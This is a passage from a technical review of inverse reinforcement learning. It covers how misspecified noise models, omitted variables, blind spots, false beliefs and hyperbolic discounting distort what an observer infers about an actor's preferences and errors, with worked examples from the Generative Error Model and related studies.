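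Suppose the sorter's true slip rate is 0.10, a fifth of the objects are red, and the model doesn't include a blind spot. The divergence is 0.65 nats per trial at η = 0.10, 0.50 at η = 0.34 and 0.58 at η = 0.60. The minimum is at 0.34, so the inflated slip rate fits better than the true one. After 100 trials, a typical 95% interval for η would run from about 0.23 to 0.45, which already excludes the true value. After 10,000 trials, it would narrow to about 0.33 to 0.35.

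The minimum of 0.50 nats per trial is also the average rate at which evidence for the blind spot accumulates once the model includes it. An observer who initially gave the blind spot a probability of one in a million would need 13.8 nats, or about 28 trials, to reach even odds. Leaving it out of the model amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no number of trials could raise.

The posterior can mislead even an observer who only wants the closest parameter value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is misspecified, the posterior is centred in the right place but may have the wrong width. In their example, an analyst estimates an average while assuming that individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 2, the analyst's 95% interval contains the true average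 only 67% of the time.

Berk showed that the posterior may never settle when several explanations are equally close to the truth. Suppose a cook takes sugar and salt equally often, but the observer considers only the possibilities that the cook takes sugar three times in four or one time in four. Both are equally far from the truth. The odds of the first against the second are 3 to the power of the number of sugars minus the number of salts. After 10,000 choices, the two counts typically differ by several dozen or more, so the observer will usually be almost certain of one possibility. Chance determines which one, and it can change as the observer sees more choices.

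### When absorbed errors distort preferences

In the sorting example, the observer already knew what the worker was supposed to do. Usually the observer has to infer the actor's preferences as well, and the inferred preferences may be correct even if the noise estimate is wrong. White's analysis allows for this, because a wrong model's parameter estimates converge to definite values as the data grow, and some of those values may still be correct.

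Imagine a shopper who cares equally about price and sugar content. Each choice is between two cereals that differ by one step in price or one step in sugar, and a step in either is worth 1 unit. The shopper chooses by softmax with β = 2, and so picks the better cereal 88.1% of the time.

The price is on the shelf, but the sugar content is in small print, and the shopper overlooks it half the time. When this happens, two cereals that differ only in sugar look the same, and the shopper picks at random. Overall, the shopper picks the one with less sugar (0.881 + 0.5)/2 = 69.0% of the time. An observer whose model has no overlooking converts both frequencies into fitted weights, meaning β times the value of a step:

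- for price, ln(0.881/0.119) = 2.0;
- for sugar, ln(0.690/0.310) = 0.80.

Sugar therefore seems to matter only 40% as much as price. An assistant that relied on these weights would choose a cereal one step cheaper over one with two steps less sugar, because it would score the first at 2.0 and the second at 1.6. The shopper would prefer the second cereal by one unit.

Now suppose the shopper overlooks the price half the time too. Both weights become 0.80, so their ratio stays at 1:1. The observer gets the preferences right but concludes that the shopper's β is 0.80 instead of 2, mistaking the systematic error for extra noise.

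Overlooking both features equally often can still distort their relative weights. If the true weights are 4 for a step in price and 1 for a step in sugar, the fitted weights are 1.05 and 0.47, so the ratio falls from 4:1 to 2.2:1. A shopper who overlooks a difference half the time chooses correctly at most 75% of the time, however much the difference matters, and this limit reduces the larger weight proportionally more than the smaller one. The relative weights stay the same only if the error shrinks every difference in log-odds by the same factor.

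Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this condition in 2024, for an observer who assumes softmax choice with a given β and allows any reward function. The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if and only if the actor follows softmax choice with some positive β, which can differ from the one the observer assumes.

They also proved that a weaker condition is enough if the observer only needs to know which policies are best. The actor may depart from softmax in any way, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best ones remain the most probable in every state. A worker who overlooks colour 40% of the time would still usually put red objects in the red bin, so the observer would infer the right goal. The fully colour-blind worker doesn't meet this condition, because red objects nearly always go in the green bin. An observer who can choose any reward function would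 conclude that the worker wants them there.

Our shopper can fail it too. Suppose sugar matters slightly more than price, with true weights of 2.5 and 2, and one cereal is a step cheaper while the other has a step less sugar. A shopper who always read the label would pick the lower-sugar cereal 62% of the time. A shopper who overlooked the label half the time would pick that cereal only 37% of the time, so the observer would infer that price matters more.

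A small violation of the condition can cause a large error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings can be exactly opposite. It proves that however slightly the actor's policy departs from softmax, the inferred reward can be almost as far from the truth as possible for some reward functions. For example, if a cook prefers sugar so slightly that they would take it 50.1% of the time, a bias of 0.2 percentage points towards salt reverses the inferred preference. This is a worst case, and a stronger preference would take a larger bias to reverse. On the same scale, even the smallest mistake about how the actor discounts later rewards, or about how actions change the world, can cause an error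 of at least 0.5, whereas a mistake about β causes none.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to rewards that have to work in new environments. In their setting, assuming the wrong β does lower a policy's score, because the score also depends on whether the policy acts with the right amount of randomness. For small errors in β, the upper limit on this loss grows with the square of the error. They also considered an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, and whose behaviour in every environment fits a nearby but wrong reward. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the expert does, and they add that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

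Distortion is also likely when an actor consistently ignores distant consequences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, missing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes softmax choice infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Across the biases tested, observers inferred the reward far less accurately when they assumed softmax with β = 10 than when they modelled the bias correctly.

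### Omitted variables in logit models

A closely related effect occurs in *logit models*, which are discrete choice models with two options. If an analyst leaves out a factor that affects the choice, its influence adds to the random term, and all the fitted coefficients shrink.

Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, explains the size of the effect, crediting the argument to a 1985 paper by Yatchew and Griliches. Suppose the omitted variable has coefficient w and variance v, and is unrelated to the variables in the model. The other coefficients shrink by a factor of about

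1 / √(1 + w²v/3.29)

where 3.29 is the variance of the random term in a standard logit model. If the omitted variable adds as much variation as the random term, the factor is about 0.7. In 100 simulations of this case, with 3,000 observations each, omitting the variable reduced the average estimate of the other coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66. The result was slightly below 0.7 because the combined random term no longer had the shape that the model assumes.

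The relative sizes of the remaining coefficients stay about the same, as when our shopper overlooks two equally important features equally often. Average predictions for the population also stay nearly as accurate. In Cramer's simulations, the average effect of the remaining variable on the probability of the outcome was 0.129 whether or not the other variable was omitted. Good average predictions therefore don't show that a noise estimate contains only noise.

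Mood, in *Logistic Regression* (2009), illustrates the problem with artificial data on who goes to university. In these data, girls are more likely to go than boys, and sex is unrelated to IQ. The coefficient for IQ is 0.80 without sex in the model and 0.99 with it. Mood warns against comparing such coefficients between groups, because the groups may differ in how much the model leaves out. Comparing estimates of β has the same problem, since a group with a lower estimate may be more careless or may have more reasons that the observer hasn't recorded.

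If the omitted variable is correlated with a recorded one, the ratios between the coefficients change too. Suppose our shopper reads every label and gives equal weight to low price, low sugar and a well-known brand, but the observer doesn't record the brand. Well-known brands tend to cost more, so a preference for them looks like indifference to price. In Mood's formula, the price coefficient first absorbs part of the brand's effect, then shrinks along with the other coefficients. Say each true coefficient is 1, and the brand measure has a variance of 1 and falls by half a unit for each step down in price. The fitted coefficients are then about 0.45 for low price and 0.90 for low sugar. Sugar seems to matter twice as much as price, although the shopper noticed both and weighted them equally.

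Overlooking the sugar content distorts the ratio for a different reason. The extra randomness occurs only in choices where sugar matters. On average, the shopper responds to half of sugar's true weight of 2.0, but the fitted weight is 0.80 rather than 1.0 because a mixture of attentive and random choices is less consistent than a steady preference of half the strength. The further drop from 1.0 to 0.80 is the same kind of shrinkage that omitted variables cause in logit models.

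### Costly mistakes under the two noise models

Under the slip model, every mistake that a blind spot predicts gives the same amount of evidence for it. Under softmax choice, the evidence depends on how much the mistake costs. Suppose the blind spot makes the actor confuse two situations that are identical except that the values of the right and wrong actions change places. The probability of the mistake with the blind spot, divided by its probability without, is

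exp(β × Q(right)) / exp(β × Q(wrong))

so the evidence is β times the value lost.

If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are interchangeable. With four actions and a loss of 1 unit per mistake, a slip rate of 0.10 corresponds to β = 3.61. They diverge when the costs vary. With a threshold of 4.60 nats, the observer reaches different verdicts:

| Value lost | Evidence, slip model (η = 0.10) | Mistakes needed | Evidence, softmax (β = 3.61) | Mistakes needed |
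|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.61 nats | 2 | 1.81 nats | 3 |
| 1 | 3.61 nats | 2 | 3.61 nats | 2 |
| 2 | 3.61 nats | 2 | 7.22 nats | 1 |

An observer who assumes the actor chooses by softmax will infer a blind spot from one serious accident, but may dismiss a minor mistake as noise even if the actor repeats it. The right interpretation depends on whether the actor takes more care when more is at stake. Someone who drops things at random, for example, is just as likely to drop valuable ones, so dropping one need not indicate a blind spot.

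If the model leaves out the blind spot, mistakes that lose more reward also distort the noise estimate more. In the sorter's 100 trials, with the rewards known to the observer, softmax without a blind spot gives β = 2.14 if every mistake loses 1 unit, compared with 3.69 when the model includes the blind spot. If mistakes on red objects lose 5 units instead, the estimate without the blind spot falls to 0.22. At that level, the model predicts that the worker will sort green objects correctly only 29% of the time, but the true figure was 92.5%. Its log-likelihood is −135.2, barely better than the −138.6 for choosing at random. The slip rate stays at 0.35 in both cases.

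The two models can be combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues, in which a person follows softmax choice 90% of the time and otherwise chooses uniformly at random. With four actions, even the worst mistake then has a probability of at least 2.5%, so it gives at most 3.61 nats of evidence. One such mistake is no longer enough to pass the threshold, and minor mistakes still count for less than serious ones.

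## Blind spots and execution noise in the Generative Error Model

In 2021, Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced the Generative Error Model (GEM) to separate an actor's blind spots from its execution noise. Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, describes an earlier model with the same purpose.

The observer in GEM already knows every relevant feature of the situation and the best action in every state. It therefore treats the actor's goal as known, and infers only what the actor fails to see and how often the actor makes execution errors. The model doesn't cover choices that come from the actor's own preferences, such as a cook taking the salt because they like it.

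### How the model works

The first test used a simulated 10 × 10 grid containing one object, either green or red. The agent should collect green objects and avoid red ones. Three features describe the state: the horizontal and vertical distances to the object, and its colour. GEM explains each action in four steps.

1. A *blind-spot vector* b has a 1 for each feature the actor cannot observe and a 0 for each one it can. The vector (0, 0, 1) describes an agent that sees both distances but not the colour. It stays the same throughout the record, and each entry has a prior probability q of being 1.
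2. The vector masks the true state. If a red object is three columns to the left and two rows up, this agent observes the position but not the colour.
3. The actor fills the gap with an assumption, for example that the object is green. The result is its *implicit state*. GEM needs this step because the observer knows the best action only for complete states.
4. The actor follows the slip model, and its intended action is the best one for its implicit state. The slip rate η can take values from 1% to 40%, in steps of about 5 points.

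The posterior over blind spots and noise is then

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) × P(η) × Πᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) × π(aᵢ | s, η)

where oᵢ is the masked observation in record i, aᵢ is the recorded action, and π is the probability of that action in step 4. The sum runs over the implicit states s that the actor might have had in mind.

Each record also includes a label for whether the action was an error. A function assigns the label by marking the action as acceptable or unacceptable, and it can accept actions slightly worse than the best one. The labels don't appear in the likelihood formula because the observer can work them out from the state and the action. The likelihood depends only on whether the action matches the best one for the implicit state.

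Three features give eight possible vectors, so on the grid an observer can compute the posterior exactly. For larger problems, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used *collapsed Gibbs sampling*. The algorithm starts with a random vector and slip rate. It repeatedly samples a new vector given the data and the current slip rate, then a new slip rate given the data and the new vector. The share of draws in which a combination occurs estimates its posterior probability. "Collapsed" means that the algorithm sums over observations and implicit states instead of sampling them, because they depend so closely on the vector that it would hardly ever change if they were held fixed.

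Step 3 may not describe every actor. Someone who cannot perceive a colour may act on what they see without imagining a particular colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues sketched a second version that learns a policy for the masked observations directly. This version can represent more kinds of behaviour but requires estimating far more. They left it for future work.

### The colour-blind agent

The agent on the grid could not see colour and treated every object as green. It also took a random action 10% of the time. Given 100 records, GEM assigned the true vector (0, 0, 1) a probability of 70%, averaged over 100 runs. It estimated the noise much less accurately, with 40% as the most likely rate of random actions, four times the true value.

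The observer can also infer which colour the agent assumed. GEM put the probability of green at about 80%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that this could describe an agent that is unsure every time, or one that assumes green eight times in ten. This agent assumed green every time, so the estimate may fall short of 100% partly because of the inflated noise. Suppose the observer initially considers green and red equally likely, and each colour calls for a different one of four possible moves. When the agent makes the move that suits a green object, the probability of green rises to 97% at η = 0.10, but only to 87.5% at η = 0.40.

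### Why the noise estimate was too high

Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the higher slip rate explains the errors better because it allows for more randomness. This can't be the full explanation, because more noise also makes the correct predictions less probable. For example, an agent with four moves and a slip rate of 10% makes its intended move 92.5% of the time. Raising the assumed rate to 40% makes each mistake four times as probable and each intended move 0.76 times as probable. Because intended moves are much more common, 100 records typical of a 10% slip rate are about five million times as probable under that rate as under 40%.

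For 40% to fit better than 35%, at least 29 of the 100 moves would have to differ from those the model predicts. The agent's own slips should produce only seven or eight of these differences. The rest must come from cases where the model's predicted move was not the one the agent intended. The experiment does not isolate the cause of this mismatch, so the analysis below considers possible causes.

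Ties are a likely candidate. If a green object is three columns to the left and two rows up, going left first takes as many steps as going up first. When the agent and the object start in random cells, 81% of starting positions have such a tie. The paper defines the optimal policy as one action per state. If the observer's policy is to go left and the agent has learned to go up, the formula treats a good move as a slip, even if the acceptability function would accept it.

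Not many ties would be needed to produce the result. If the agent's intended move differs from the observer's policy in 23% of the recorded states, 40% is the best-fitting slip rate on the grid. If it differs in 40% of them, the best fit would be about 58%. The grid stops at 40%, so a most likely value of 40% may mean that a higher rate would have fit the data better.

Some of the same researchers had already met this problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which studied an agent that learns about its own blind spots by watching an expert. They warned that two different actions can both be acceptable, so a mismatch with the expert need not be an error. In one of their set-ups, the agent therefore asked the expert about each mismatch after the demonstration.

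Imperfect training could have had the same effect as ties, since the simulated agent may have learned parts of its policy badly. A wrong assumption about how the agent fills in the colour is a less likely cause. Suppose that in the model the agent assumes green half the time and red half the time, and the two colours call for different moves. Both moves then fit the model, and the noise estimate depends on how often the agent makes one of the other two. It does so in 5% of cases, which still implies a slip rate of 10%.

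Dividing the probability 1 − η equally among all the best moves in each state would test the explanation. If the estimate then fell to about 10%, ties were the cause. If it stayed high, a simulated agent that copies the observer's policy exactly, apart from random slips, would show whether the training caused the high estimate.

### Fixing the noise too low

Although GEM estimates the noise badly, including that estimate still helped it identify blind spots in a test by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They compared it with a baseline that fixed η at 0.01, just high enough to avoid probabilities of zero. When the agent's true slip rate was 30%, the baseline explained random moves as additional blind spots, while the version that estimated η recovered the true vector.

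A rough calculation shows how strongly an underestimated slip rate can favour false blind spots. With four moves and a slip rate of 30%, the agent departs from its intended move 22.5% of the time. If the observer fixes η at 0.01, the log-likelihood of 100 typical records under the true vector is about −135. For an agent that sees nothing, and so moves in each direction equally often, the log-likelihood of any 100 records is −139. Total blindness fits better than the truth if the real agent departs from its intended moves 24 or more times, which should happen in about two runs out of five. With η at 0.30, the log-likelihood under the true vector is about −78, and the observer has no reason to add blind spots.

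### Salt and sugar in a mock kitchen

In the second experiment, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then made 25 dishes from memory as random orders came in. After every five dishes, they had a minute to look at the menu again. The kitchen had 14 ingredients in 14 places. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. At each step, a participant either took an ingredient or served the dish. Participants could add ingredients in any order, so an error meant adding one that the dish did not need or already had, or serving the dish incomplete.

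The experiment produced 2,420 records, and about 24% of the actions were errors. Mistakes with salt and sugar accounted for 7.23 percentage points and other errors for 16.78.

GEM described the state with 22 features: the dish, whether each of seven possible ingredients had gone in, and what was in each of the 14 places. To keep the problem manageable, Ramakrishnan and colleagues allowed blind spots only for the contents of the places, and no more than three at a time. That leaves 470 possible blind-spot vectors, so a random guess would be right 0.2% of the time. They analysed each participant separately. GEM's accuracy in finding the true vector, which had blind spots only at the salt and the sugar, reached about 30%.

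Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared estimating the noise level η with fixing it at two values. Fixing it at 0.01 gave very poor results, because the model again attributed ordinary errors to blind spots. Fixing it at 0.20 did slightly better than estimating it. That value was close to the true error rate, which was about 18% of actions excluding the salt and sugar mistakes. They treat this version as an oracle, because an observer would rarely know the right value in practice. They argue for estimating the noise for this reason and because participants differed in how many errors they made.

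An accuracy of 30% is far above chance but would still give the wrong vector for most people. There was little data for each participant. At the average rates, 60 records contain about four mistakes with salt and sugar and ten other errors. The measure is also strict, since a vector that includes the salt but not the sugar counts as wrong. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues used GEM to infer what people thought was in the salt's place, the most likely answer was sugar, so the model could capture the confusion.

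Some of the other errors were probably systematic too. With 25 orders and three dishes, each dish came up about eight times, and someone who misremembered a recipe could make the same mistake each time. GEM has no variable for this, so it has to treat the repeated mistake as a series of slips or, if a blind spot happens to predict it, as a failure to perceive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term combines carelessness, limited training and wrong ideas about the world. They add that modelling more of these causes separately could make them even harder to tell apart.

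### A poor noise estimate can still protect the blind-spot estimate

On the grid, GEM's estimate of the blind spot was mostly right, although its noise estimate was far off. The noise parameter was still useful because it gave the model another way to explain stray actions, and for that purpose overestimating the noise does less harm than greatly underestimating it.

Suppose an observer in the kitchen, where there are 15 actions, initially gives a particular confusion a probability of 1 in 200, then sees a mistake that the confusion predicts. By the formula for L(η), this one mistake raises the probability to 88% if the observer assumes a slip rate of 1%, so a single random slip is enough for a false finding. At an assumed slip rate of 20%, the probability is 23% after one such mistake and 95% after two. At 40%, it is 11% after one and 74% after two. The observer is less certain at 40% than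 at 20%, but at both rates it takes two mistakes to make the confusion more likely than not.

Researchers who measure perception use a noise parameter in the same way. They fit a curve showing how often a person answers correctly as a stimulus gets stronger, and estimate the person's sensitivity from the curve's position and slope. Even people with excellent senses sometimes miss an obvious stimulus through inattention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, at which the curve levels off at 97.5% because half the guesses are right. If the fitted curve must rise to 100%, a lapse on an easy trial distorts the sensitivity estimate. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* therefore lets the lapse rate vary between 0 and 10%, citing earlier evidence that this reduces the bias from isolated lapses.

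The protection has limits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that with very noisy data, an observer may be unable to tell an actor who has a blind spot and little noise from one who has no blind spot and a lot of noise. They call such cases ill-posed and recommend strong priors. An inflated noise estimate is also a bad guide to how much training the actor needs.

### Later methods for inferring what people miss

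Several methods from 2026 drop one or more of GEM's assumptions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does not assume that the observer knows the goal. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee, but pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The method gives each feature of the task its own weight in the reward function, θᵢ, and its own inverse temperature, βᵢ. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ near 0) or wasn't attending to it (βᵢ near 0).

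The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which is a sign of a blind spot or execution noise. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised a normalised measure of reward by 0.021. The measure fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched what it had learned. The researchers chose the feature named in the explanation, so it was always the right one, and the study tested the request but not the robot's ability to detect inattention. To represent noise levels, the method assigns each feature either a high or a low β, with both values tuned in advance on simulated data rather than estimated from the person's own demonstrations.

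*POPKI* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also infers preferences, and describes what an actor can see with a binary mask much like GEM's blind-spot vector. Its model is applied to animations in which agents choose between two objects. If an agent repeatedly approaches one object while a wall hides the other, the choice reveals little about its preferences, because it may not know that the second object exists. The model uses the layout of the scene to calculate what is visible, records what the agent has seen, and predicts how surprised people will be by the agent's next choice. Chen and colleagues report that these predictions closely match human ratings. They set the amount of random variation in the agent's path in advance, so the model does not have to separate blind spots from an unknown level of noise.

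Blind spots can also be estimated from what a person could have seen, instead of being inferred from their mistakes. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that follows someone around a house where objects have moved. It uses the person's position and the direction their body faces to estimate which objects they have seen, and assumes they believe the others are still in their old places. The robot can then mention a misplaced pan before the person goes looking for it. *MindHelper* (2026) sets a similar task but requires the robot to stay silent until the false belief gets in the way. Tracking line of sight would not have revealed the blind spot in the mock kitchen, though, because participants could see both the salt and the sugar but could not tell them apart.

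Large and varied records can also help. In *Decomposing response inhibition*, Wang, Kaufmann and Dayan (2026) analysed a task in which 3,567 children pressed a button to match an arrow, but had to hold back if a stop signal replaced it. Each child completed 360 trials, and the delay before the stop signal varied between trials. The model has separate parameters for failing to perceive a signal, how much the child minds each kind of error, and random choice. Wang and colleagues recovered the parameters reliably in validation tests. Children with higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder perceived the arrow's direction slightly less precisely and were less sensitive to the penalties for errors and delay. The second result needs some care, because under softmax choice the absolute size of the penalties depends on how the model sets the scale.

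Sometimes the observer has the blind spot. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, an observer may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The data fit equally well with doctors who make no mistakes. The observer's choice between these explanations depends on whether they trust the records or the doctors more.

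Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors acted nearly optimally, perhaps on information missing from the records. Their method searches for the smallest changes to the reward in each episode that would make the recorded actions nearly optimal, and uses the total size of these changes to measure how much information may be missing. In simulated navigation tasks, the total was 1.2 or 1.1 when the records left out one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when they left out two. In real intensive-care data, it was 13.7 when the method used only the time of each decision and 5.6 when it used all the recorded features. With all those features, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and adding the method's reward changes raised this to 89%. But the method would also treat any real mistakes by the clinicians as missing information, much as GEM attributed slips to blind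 spots when its noise was fixed at 1%.

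## False beliefs and planning biases as rivals to noise

People who see everything relevant may still repeat a mistake. They may be wrong about what an action will do, or they may make a sensible plan and give in to temptation halfway through. If a model includes these causes, the observer doesn't have to treat such mistakes as noise, but has to infer more unknowns from the same choices.

### Temptation on the way to a cafe

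Evans and colleagues studied walkers on a small map with two identical donut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. One walker, Alice, follows the shortest route to the cafe but turns into a donut shop she passes on the way. Her route is inefficient whichever place she prefers. If she wanted a donut, the other donut shop was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

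Her behaviour makes sense under *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. People who discount this way can change their minds as a reward gets closer. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the $100.

Suppose that k = 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the cafe is worth 24. When Alice sets out, the nearer donut shop is four steps away and the cafe is eight:

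donut: 10/(1 + 4) = 2.0; cafe: 24/(1 + 8) = 2.7

She heads for the cafe. After four steps, the second donut shop is one step away and the cafe is still four:

donut: 10/(1 + 1) = 5.0; cafe: 24/(1 + 4) = 4.8

Now Alice prefers the donut. She is a *naive* planner, who assumed that she would keep weighing the options as she did at the start. Beth has the same tastes but is a *sophisticated* planner, who predicts that she would give in, so she takes a ten-step detour that avoids the donut shop. At the start, the cafe by this route is worth 24/11 ≈ 2.2 to her, still slightly more than the nearer donut.

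With these distances, a naive planner takes Alice's route only if the cafe is worth between 18 and 25. Below 18 she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above 25 she would resist the second shop.

The observer in Evans and colleagues' model infers five things together: how much the walker likes each place, what she believes about which places are open, how impatient she is, whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated, and the β of her softmax noise. Each has a uniform prior over a limited range. For every combination on a grid of values, a program plans as a walker with those values would and calculates the probability of the recorded steps. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over all five.

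The posterior favours two explanations of Alice's route, that the noise is very high or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donut shop, but not much more.

A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. Suppose the noodle shop on her route is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether she is aware of this. She may have been avoiding the donuts, choosing at random or heading for noodles. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew the shop was closed.

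### How the noise prior changes the inferred preference

In a third example, the observer sees the same walker on three occasions. She eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once, taking Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because the detour is hard to explain if she prefers donuts. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. This also makes its predictions of her later choices vaguer.

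Evans and colleagues found that the figure of 0.59 rises as the prior probability of high noise falls. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that with little noise, the three walks have a probability of 4% for someone who prefers the cafe and 0.5% for someone who prefers donuts. With a lot of noise, the probabilities are 1% and 2%. An observer who initially thinks the two preferences equally likely then reaches these conclusions:

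| Prior probability of high noise | Probability that she prefers the cafe |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 81% |

The walks are the same in every row. An observer who expects a lot of noise can dismiss the detour as noise and count the visits, but one who expects little has to explain the detour.

Evans and colleagues designed the walks, so they had no real walker's preferences to check the model against and compared it with human judgement instead. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. The reported margin of 7 points is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers. A 95% interval would run from about 40% to 68%, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people would agree with the model. But if people had simply counted visits, nearly everyone would have answered donuts.

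People's explanations also depended on background information. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her go to the cafe twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. When 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. Temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, so a Bayesian observer gives it less weight.

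### When a planning bias looks exactly like a preference

Watching Alice for longer would rule out some explanations, but in other cases no amount of data can separate a planning bias from a preference. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a naive planner goes home.

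Suppose a second person likes having a membership (a reward of 1), dislikes exercise (a reward of −1) and places no value on the later benefits. For this person too, joining is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less than skipping it. If both people follow softmax choice with β = 1, each joins 73.1% of the time and, having joined, exercises 26.9% of the time. Yet the first person wants to exercise and fails to carry out the plan, while the second has no wish to exercise and may not discount later rewards at all.

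Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length. In these environments, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but calls for a different policy in someone who discounts consistently. This holds for naive and sophisticated planners, and for *resolute* ones, who stick to their original plan. It holds even when the observer knows the noise level and the discounting curve exactly.

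The theorem is compatible with the cafe result because it allows any reward function, whereas Evans and colleagues attach utility to the restaurants. Their assumption excludes a walker who enjoys approaching a cafe and then turning away. Economists need such restrictions even when people discount consistently. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) explains that analysts cannot use choice probabilities to separate the discount factor from current payoffs unless they restrict preferences.

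### Turning unexplained errors into beliefs

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, fix the noise level and let beliefs vary. They assume a person acts almost optimally according to an *internal model*, the person's own beliefs about how actions change the world. For example, a player who crashes a spacecraft may be using controls that would be right if the craft fell as slowly as the player believes.

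The amount of false belief this approach finds depends on the chosen noise level, because more of one can make up for less of the other, as in the example of the cooks deciding whether to attempt a soufflé. Suppose a player has a left and a right button, and moving right is worth 1 more than moving left. The player believes that each button works as labelled with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. The player therefore expects pressing right to be worth 2q − 1 more than pressing left, so the choices depend only on β × (2q − 1).

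A player with β = 2 who trusts the buttons completely presses right 88.1% of the time. An observer who fixes β at 5 would infer q = 0.7 from the same record and wrongly conclude that the player thinks the buttons fail three times in ten. Conversely, if the player really has β = 5 and q = 0.7, an observer who fixes β at 2 would miss the player's false belief.

Reddy and colleagues' method, *inverse soft Q-learning*, uses records of a person doing several tasks whose reward functions the observer knows. Each task i has its own action values Qᵢ, but one internal model T applies to all of them. The method has three parts:

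1. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Qᵢ(s, a)). There is no separate β to estimate, so the size of the known rewards sets the noise.
2. The action values have to follow from the internal model. Qᵢ(s, a) should equal the average of Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′) over the next states s′ that T predicts. Here γ is the discount factor, and Vᵢ(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Qᵢ(s′, a′)) over all actions.
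3. The algorithm looks for values and beliefs that make the recorded actions probable, and adds a penalty proportional to the square of any mismatch in step 2.

The fit uses the person's actions but not the actual outcomes, so T can represent the outcomes the person seems to have expected, even if they never happened.

When an observer sees a player attempt only one task, too many false beliefs could make the player's actions look sensible. If a player who wants to reach the top-right corner of a grid keeps pressing "down", the observer can explain this by supposing that the player expects "down" to jump straight to that corner from any square. If the player also tries to reach other squares, the same beliefs have to explain all those attempts. With four buttons, the player can expect guaranteed jumps to at most four places from each square, so these beliefs cannot account for many different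 targets.

Reddy and colleagues also tested an *action-intent prior*. It assumes that people may confuse one action with another, but don't expect results that no action could produce. The internal model becomes

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a), where the sum runs over all actions b

Here a is the button the person pressed and b is the action they thought it would perform. On a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, this reduces the number of free values in the internal model from 9,408 to 588.

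They tested both restrictions on a 7 × 7 grid with two simulated players whose beliefs about the buttons were wrong. Each of the 49 squares could be a target, and the method had 1,000 demonstrations for each task it used. One player had the same wrong beliefs everywhere, while the other's varied by location. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks increased, and the first player's were much easier to learn. The action-intent prior improved the estimates for the first player but had mixed effects for the second, even though both players' beliefs satisfied it.

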